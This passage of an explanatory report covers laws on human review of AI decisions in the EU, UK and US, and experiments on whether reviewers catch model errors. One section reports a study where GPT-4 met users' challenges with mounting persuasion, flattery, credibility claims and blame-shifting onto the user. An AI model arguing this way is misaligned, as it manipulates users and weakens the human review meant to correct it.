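- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files

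The provider assesses this itself. Human involvement can count only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that gives each CV a suitability score would not, because the score is already part of assessing the candidate. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules doesn't help, because the European Commission would judge their combined effect on the decision. The same applies to systems of cooperating agents.

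The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their work performance, reliability or health. Most tools that rank people do this, so providers of hiring software can rarely use the exemption.

The Commission has good reason not to exempt a tool merely because a person approves its results. A provider cannot know when it sells the tool how carefully its customers will review the results, and if a sentence about human approval were enough to qualify for the exemption, every vendor would write one. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who were free to ignore biased recommendations mostly followed them. Vendors can still reasonably object that the exemption exists for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and that a careful reviewer who works through each file independently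 does reduce a tool's influence. It may seem unfair to treat a tool used this way like one whose results nobody questions.

Under the draft, a provider that presents a general office assistant as suitable for practically anything, and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the assistant sorting job applicants. Read literally, the draft would make many popular assistants high-risk. Providers will probably respond with clearer exclusions, which would move the risk to their customers.

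Suppose the supplier of the furniture retailer's assistant has clearly ruled out its use in hiring, but the personnel manager uploads fifty CVs and asks it for the best five. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment, which a shop could hardly produce. The original supplier would normally have to help, but the July regulation releases suppliers that have clearly ruled out such a change. It is uncertain whether a single use by one manager counts as changing the assistant's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In the meantime, the safest policy is to forbid staff to use the assistant for hiring.

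### Content that needs a label

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Two of its duties fall on providers. If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The marking duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

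Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

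The duty to disclose does not apply to public-interest text if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper that uses a model to draft an article on a new tax can leave out the label if an editor reviews the article and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it.

This exception is one of the few places where a company benefits under EU law from having a person check ordinary text. The review itself qualifies the company, and Article 50 doesn't require the text to be accurate. If a partner at KPMG had read the firm's error-filled report on AI before publication, the firm could probably have claimed the exception even if the partner hadn't checked any of the citations. A company in a hurry may therefore have someone read a text quickly just to avoid an embarrassing label.

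The exception has a sensible defence. Newspaper readers have never known which sentences an intern drafted, and they complain to the publisher when something is wrong. A publisher that accepts responsibility can be made to correct an article or pay damages, however the text was written. That threat may not make publishers review the text carefully. A publisher that relies on the exception should at least record who reviewed the text and what they checked, since an authority that asks for proof will want more than the publisher's word.

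### Token reviewers under the GDPR

The most important rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the GDPR, which predates the AI Act and is already in force. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

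Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewording that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

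The rule applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which raises the question of whether it covers a bank employee who clicks "refuse" because a computer produced a low score. The Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

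The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The credit bureau would not have to explain its method to the customer, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know the method.

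The SCHUFA judgment weakens the defence, used by software vendors such as Workday in its American lawsuit, that customers make the hiring decisions. Under the judgment's reasoning, a vendor in Europe whose scores largely determined those decisions could be making automated decisions itself. How far this extends is disputed. The case involved two separate companies, and an employer that runs its own tool does not create the same gap, because it can be asked about both the ranking and the decision. The finding also depended on how strongly the banks followed the score, so a score that lenders regularly set aside would be a different case.

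The Uber litigation deals with the quality of the review. Drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Software had flagged them, and Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had then examined the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

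This is consistent with guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. They require the review to be more than a "token gesture", and to be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch judgment does not bind courts in other countries, but it shows what evidence a company needs. The company should be able to show who reviewed the case, what that person could see, how long they took and whether they had ever changed a result, because a box marked "reviewed by" is not enough.

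The last of these, the override rate, is useful but easy to misread. If a reviewer has confirmed 2,000 flags in a row, a court may suspect that nobody was really reviewing them. But a very accurate tool would also lead to few overrides, and a company could raise its rate by having reviewers overturn sound decisions. Testing reviewers with known errors would be a better way to check whether they are really reviewing, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires it.

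### A model that drafts marketing copy

A retailer's marketing team uses a language model to write product descriptions, a newsletter and social media captions. None of these uses is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply and the retailer does not have to assign anyone to oversight. It must still give its copywriters some support in learning about AI. If they enter customers' names or purchases to personalise the newsletter, the GDPR applies to that data.

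An ordinary product description doesn't need a label under Article 50, because selling a sofa is hardly a matter of public interest. A blog post about the fire safety of upholstery might need to be labelled as AI-generated, unless somebody reviews it and takes editorial responsibility. The retailer would be wise to have the post reviewed even if it is labelled, since a label would not protect a customer who followed wrong advice about fire.

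Pictures need more care. A realistic generated image of a sofa the shop sells, in a living room that doesn't exist, could arguably be a deepfake, because it resembles an existing object and may appear to be a photograph. If it shows a softer fabric than the real sofa has, it may also mislead buyers, which consumer law prohibits whether a model or a photographer produced the picture. The same applies to a description that promises sixty days for returns when the policy is thirty. The retailer will be held to that promise even though the AI Act doesn't require anybody to check it.

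The rules change when the same team advertises a job. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the model only turns them into prose, the European Commission's draft treats this as a narrow procedural task. If the model chooses the qualifications itself, the system is high-risk, because an unnecessary degree requirement can exclude people before anyone has applied. Software that decides which users of a social network see the advertisement is generally high-risk too.

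### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose the retailer receives 400 applications for a job as warehouse manager. A vendor's tool built on a language model scores each CV against the job description. The recruiter reads the top 20 carefully, rejects some despite their high scores and invites six people to interview.

This is a high-risk use, and the draft guidelines contain an almost identical example, in which recruiters can override the ranking but it remains the primary input for their decision. The exemption for limited tasks does not apply because scoring applicants is profiling. From 2 December 2027, the vendor will have to supply a tool that a recruiter can understand, override and stop. The retailer will have to appoint a capable overseer, keep the logs and tell applicants about the system. If the vendor puts the tool on the market before that date and does not change its design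 afterwards, the AI Act may never impose these duties on either company.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. The recruiter carefully read 20 applications, but the tool rejected the other 380, or 95% of the total, without anyone looking at them. A court could well find that those rejections were solely automated, even though she reviewed the shortlist.

The retailer might reply that automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract. The authorities accept this in their 2018 guidelines for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't realistically find suitable candidates without an automated first sift. The argument is weaker for 400 applications, which one recruiter could read in 20 hours at three minutes each. That would be expensive for a furniture shop, but feasible. Even if the exception applies, a rejected applicant must be able to ask for a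 person to reconsider the application.

The retailer could reduce its risk in a few ways. The recruiter could read all 400 CVs in the tool's order and decide on each one, although the order may still influence her. Alternatively, the tool could apply only requirements that are easy to verify, such as a forklift licence, and a person could read the CVs of everyone who meets them. A rejection for lacking the licence would still be automated, but the applicant could understand it and correct a mistake. Checking a random sample of the rejected CVs would help the retailer find faults in the tool, but would not make the remaining rejections human decisions.

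To find out whether the tool disadvantages a group, the retailer may need data on applicants' ethnic origin or disability, which the GDPR normally restricts. Article 4a, which the July regulation added to the AI Act, allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It does not oblige them to look for bias. The retailer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not pass the data to anyone else. This seems to rule out pasting the data into an outside supplier's language model for analysis.

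## What do other countries, professions and financial regulators require?

Suppose the furniture retailer used the same tool to rank its 400 applicants in Britain, California or Colorado. All three regulate important decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan, so these rules don't require anyone to check a newsletter or a product description. They differ on what a person must do for a decision to count as human, and what the company owes the applicant if nobody did it.

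### Britain now allows more automated decisions

UK law, like Article 22 of the GDPR, used to prohibit significant decisions by software alone unless an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed that, with the new rules taking effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A company can now rely on its own legitimate interests to let software decide, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the outcome.

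These duties apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", in the words of the ICO's draft guidance. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, a company has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that settle the question for particular kinds of case.

The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, has the clearest test. Human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". Somebody must weigh up and interpret the result before applying it, and must be free to change it. If an employee looks at a rejection only after the applicant complains, that review is one of the safeguards, but the original decision was still automated.

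The ICO published new draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stands until the new one is final. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year. A statutory code of practice will follow. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation and does not bind the courts, but a company that ignores it will have trouble persuading the ICO that its reviewers had any real role in decisions.

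Many employers may be covered by these rules without knowing it. The ICO looked at how 30 employers recruit and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to the legal directory Chambers. An impact assessment the ICO (2026) issued in May cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

### In California, real review takes a tool outside the rules

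California's rules on automated decision-making technology, under the state's privacy law, apply from 1 January 2027. They cover a technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with "any other information that is relevant", and have the authority to make or change the decision (National Law Review reproduces the wording). A recruiter who rejects a candidate after seeing only a score of 82 doesn't meet the second requirement, even if the recruiter is well trained and senior.

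The employment law firm Littler points out that an employer that meets all three parts is entirely exempt from the rules. This gives companies a financial reason to pay for proper review. It also leaves each company to judge its own reviewers, and outsiders may not learn that the reviewers only glanced at the scores until somebody complains. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems avoid that problem because they don't count human approval in a provider's favor.

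A business must tell people before it uses a covered tool. It must then either let them opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an important exception for hiring. A business need not offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Most small firms are also exempt, because the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

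### Colorado's law changed before it began

Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower law that replaced it (Lowenstein Sandler). The new law drops the duties to manage risk and to take reasonable care against discrimination, so earlier descriptions of "the Colorado AI Act" are out of date.

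The new law applies from 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 none of its duties are in force. Two things could still change that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. The state's attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, which the law firm Davis Polk treats as a condition for the law to start. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the same start date without that condition. The final rules do not seem to have been published yet.

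Colorado's law defines real review more precisely than any of the others. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, "meaningful human review" requires a trained person who can approve, change or override the decision, who considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and who "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the tool is for, where it is unreliable and the main factors behind its output. In practice, "primary evidence" means the CV or bank statement rather than the model's summary of it. I doubt any other phrase in these laws does as much to distinguish real review from approving the output without checking it.

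The right to this review is weaker than the definition suggests, because a company owes it only after an adverse outcome, if the person asks, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU AI Act.

The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed much more in draft rules from August. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer could not use automated decision tools. The company would have 45 days to respond, with reasons specific to the evidence. One example in the draft seems inconsistent with the statute, though. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit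 card, and the reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the software worked and that the credit score was below the cut-off, without looking again at the evidence behind the score.

The attorney general revised the draft on 6 October, and businesses still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) presents the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The main one is to a presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argues that this penalizes companies for using accurate tools, because a good recruiter and a good tool will usually agree. This is a fair point, but a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and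 only the company has that evidence. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules.

The retailer's rejected applicants would have different rights in each place. In Britain, the 380 rejections that nobody reviewed would probably count as automated decisions, but they would be lawful if the retailer has a legal ground, uses no sensitive data and offers the safeguards. In California, the rules would cover them if the retailer is large enough, though the hiring exception might remove the right to appeal. In Colorado, each of the 380 rejected applicants could ask for a review. If one in ten did, the retailer would have 38 applications to reconsider, which would be hard to call commercially unreasonable.

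### Lawyers and auditors

A lawyer has to check a model's work even when no law on automated decisions applies. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on its output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in the full set. But before filing anything in court, the lawyer must check the analysis and citations and correct any errors.

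The opinion is advisory, but the ethics rules that individual states have adopted bind lawyers, and so does Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a filing certifies that it follows "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and a judge can punish a lawyer who has not done this checking.

Some courts have added rules of their own. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires filers to disclose on the first page of a brief that they used generative AI to prepare it. This alerts the judge but doesn't verify the content. California's court system went further in 2025, requiring courts that allow generative AI to have a policy that judges and staff who use it must take reasonable steps to verify the output. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde*, a 2025 case about invented citations, that lawyers who use AI for research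 have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

Auditors have a similar duty, but it depends more on records. Under the international auditing standard ISA 220, the engagement partner takes overall responsibility for the quality of the audit, and its guidance names automation bias as a threat to the auditor's judgement. ISA 230 requires files from which "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" could understand the work and its conclusions. A tick beside a model's summary would not meet that test, because the experienced auditor could not tell what the original auditor had compared the summary with. These standards bind auditors in countries that have adopted them, including the UK. The United States has its own equivalents.

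The duty covers audits, not all of an audit firm's work. Deloitte's reports for governments and KPMG's marketing report on AI were not audits, so the duty did not require the firms to document their citation checks.

### Doubts among financial regulators

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, questioned keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Their remarks did not change any rules.

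Britain can already assign that kind of accountability through its Senior Managers Regime, which requires banks and insurers to give named executives responsibility for specific parts of the business. Regulators can penalise an executive if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Bank of England's principles on model risk, which apply to larger banks, also require a senior manager to be accountable for how the bank manages its models.

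The argument for holding senior managers accountable is that they can change the software, the workload and the rules for stopping the system, while an employee who approves 300 outputs a day can't. But accountability works mostly after the event. It won't help a customer whose loan the bank wrongly refused this morning, and an executive who fears a penalty may order more staff to sign more outputs. It also doesn't exempt the bank from the UK's data protection rules, which entitle that customer to human intervention if software alone made the decision.

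Other financial regulators still want a person to approve outputs. In November 2024 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission told licensed firms that use language models for investment advice, recommendations or research to have a human in the loop review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The city's banking regulator had asked for a similar approach in the early stages of customer-facing generative AI. Both regulators were responding to what models could do in 2024 and were concerned about fabrication. The British and international officials were discussing governance more broadly, so their position conflicts with Hong Kong's less than it may seem. For example, a firm could have a named executive who decides that investment advice needs approval and meeting notes do not.

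American banks may have less guidance on generative AI and agents. Monitaur, a software company that sells products to fill this gap, reports that SR 26-2, a supervisory letter on model risk, does not cover them.

### What the voluntary standards add

None of these laws explains how to organise the work of oversight, but two voluntary standards offer some guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and companies that follow it define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including fabrication (which NIST calls confabulation) and people relying too heavily on a system. One of its suggested actions is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output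 before release and during use.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. A company assesses its risks, selects controls from a list and explains any it leaves out, and an outside auditor can certify the result. The certificate is evidence of a process, not of how many errors people catch. The same is true of a certificate under the European quality management standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 lacks that standard's presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

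A voluntary standard can gain legal force if a contract requires it or a statute rewards it. Colorado's 2024 law would have protected companies that followed either standard, but the 2026 law dropped this protection, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. Texas, by contrast, offers a defence in its AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A company qualifies if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework.

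| Rule | Trigger | Human role required | Date in force | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks | 5 February 2026 | Yes; the ICO's guidance is not |
| California's automated decision rules | Significant decision without human involvement, by a covered business | Hear appeals, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
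| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | Review primary evidence on request, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Yes |
| US Federal Rule 11 | Filing in a federal civil case | Make a reasonable inquiry first | Already in force | Yes |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyer uses generative AI | Verify to a degree that suits the task | Issued July 2024 | No, but state ethics rules are |
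| ISA 220 and 230 | Audit of financial statements | Take responsibility and document the work | Already in force | Where a country has adopted them |
| Hong Kong securities circular | Investment advice, recommendations or research | Check facts before the output reaches the user | November 2024 | Regulator's expectation of licensed firms |
| NIST framework and supplement | Company's choice | Define and document oversight | Published 2023 and 2024 | No |
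| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company's choice, or a contract | Assign responsibilities and select controls | Published December 2023 | Only through a contract |

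## Do people catch a language model's mistakes?

Article 14 of the AI Act, Colorado's definition of review and a lawyer's duty to verify all rest on the assumption that a capable person has a good chance of noticing errors in a model's output. Experiments support this only in part. In the studies below, people rejected between about a fifth and well over half of the wrong advice they got from an AI system, and adopted much of the rest. The share they rejected depended on their expertise and on whether they could have found the answer without help.

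Two rates describe how well a reviewer checks a model's output. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to incorrect ones. Researchers have mostly studied the catch rate, but the wrong-override rate matters just as much once a model is usually right.

### Doctors with flawed advice

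*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a summer 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

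Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations, compared with 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the flawed ones, and physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of them. Some physicians may never have read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the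 training may have helped, but it didn't make the physicians immune to flawed advice. A furniture retailer would probably give a support agent much less than the 20 hours of training they received. A similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning signals help.

Doctors followed bad advice before language models existed. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors with less experience of reading them, along with advice that was sometimes wrong. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports that when the advice was wrong, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis. The stated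 source made no difference to accuracy, although the radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to a second opinion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammogram images on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were actually simulated. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Neighbouring categories on such a scale can be hard to tell apart, which probably made a wrong suggestion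 easier to accept than a wrong diagnosis would be.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The largest set of experiments tested people with no special expertise. In *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this type is how long a hundred machines need to make a hundred parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people say a hundred.

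In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o for help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

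The third study tested a remedy on 450 people. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

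| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even with money at stake, people whose chatbot gave wrong answers did much worse than people without a chatbot. Feedback is also hard to reproduce at work. A support agent who approves a false statement about returns may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it weeks later from an angry customer.

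The second study gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but followed wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). A 30-second puzzle is very different from the last hour of a shift, so the result doesn't show that a heavy workload is harmless.

Participants with a chatbot were also more confident. In the first study, their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which persists when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. A company that asks reviewers to flag only outputs they feel unsure about may therefore get too few flags.

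Across all three studies, which covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 attempts, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer in place of their own reasoning. The term is too harsh for some of this behaviour. More than half of the answers people gave without help were wrong, so many participants had little sound reasoning to give up, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate (Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026)). Nobody had asked the participants to check the chatbot. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments don't fully show how people use AI outside the laboratory.

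### When the model argues back

A reviewer who doubts an answer may just ask the model whether it is sure. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happens next by logging 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The employees were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the model mostly defended its first recommendation, and did so more forcefully the more the consultants pressed. It began by adding statistics that supported its conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised greater care, but still recommended the same brand. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant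 had failed to supply the financial data.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that the whole human-in-the-loop arrangement is compromised. One task with a model from 2023 can't support such a broad claim. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in to a wrong recommendation, or how they compared with people who had checked the figures elsewhere. Choosing a brand is also a matter of judgement, so the consultants couldn't look up the answer. An employee who needs to know whether a customer has thirty or sixty days to return something can check the returns policy without using the model.

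A model's defence of its answer adds little evidence that the answer is right, because the defence comes from the same model. If a model changed its answer whenever someone challenged it, the change wouldn't show that the original answer was wrong either.

### Deciding first, then seeing the AI's answer

To reduce deference to a machine, psychologists usually suggest making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians and final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system that was not a language model. Half saw the system's suggestion before answering, while the others answered first, then saw the suggestion and could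 revise their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then let it deteriorate, so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something had broken.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By then, people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. Those who answered first did about equally well throughout before seeing the suggestion, but they gave up better answers after seeing it.

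Participants may have begun to doubt their own hearing after repeatedly disagreeing with a system they believed was 96% accurate, since their confidence in their own judgment fell before their trust in the system did. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly about changes.

The order did matter in a larger experiment, led by Orson Xu, with nearly 800 people and an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's team compared deference under the two sequences, while Schlicker's group tested an extreme case, a system that failed completely after a good start. Schlicker's sample was also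 small, and 18 of the 48 participants were still students. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is a plausible measure, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Schlicker and colleagues also point out that "successful oversight" can mean that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or only that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first test when the system was good, scoring 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and failed the second when the system was bad.

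### When does review raise accuracy?

In the first block, nine of the AI's ten suggestions were right, but the physicians scored lower than the AI. They must have rejected some right suggestions, so deference doesn't explain their lower score. The figures imply that they rejected roughly 10% to 21% of the right suggestions, depending on how they handled the wrong one.

A short formula captures the trade. Let p be the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, d the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. Without review, accuracy is 1 − p. With review, the correct outputs are those that were right and that the reviewer left alone, plus those that were wrong and that the reviewer fixed:

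accuracy with review = (1 − p)(1 − w) + p·d

Subtracting 1 − p leaves the gain from review:

gain = p·d − (1 − p)·w

Suppose that a model gets 2% of its replies wrong, and that a reviewer fixes 60% of the errors but spoils 2% of the correct replies. Of 1,000 replies, the reviewer fixes 12 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils about 20 of the 980 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 98.0% to about 97.2%, even though the reviewer catches most of the errors and rarely spoils a correct reply. To break even, the reviewer would have to spoil no more than about 1.2% of the correct replies. This limit is p·d/(1 − p), where p is the model's error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer fixes.

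| Model's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 2% | +10.4 points |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | +1.1 points |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | −0.8 points |
| 2% | 60% | 0.5% | +0.7 points |
| 2% | 20% | 0.5% | −0.1 points |

These numbers are illustrative, but the trend they show isn't in doubt. As a model improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change. A reviewer who clearly improved the results of a 2023 model can therefore make those of a 2026 model slightly worse, even if the reviewer is just as skilled as before.

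By the same formula, a reviewer improves on a model only if the model's error rate is above w/(d + w). Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, so they would have improved on the chatbot only if it was wrong more than about 27% of the time. For participants with incentives and feedback, the threshold drops to about 16%. Both thresholds are too low, because some participants who rejected a wrong answer then gave a different wrong answer.

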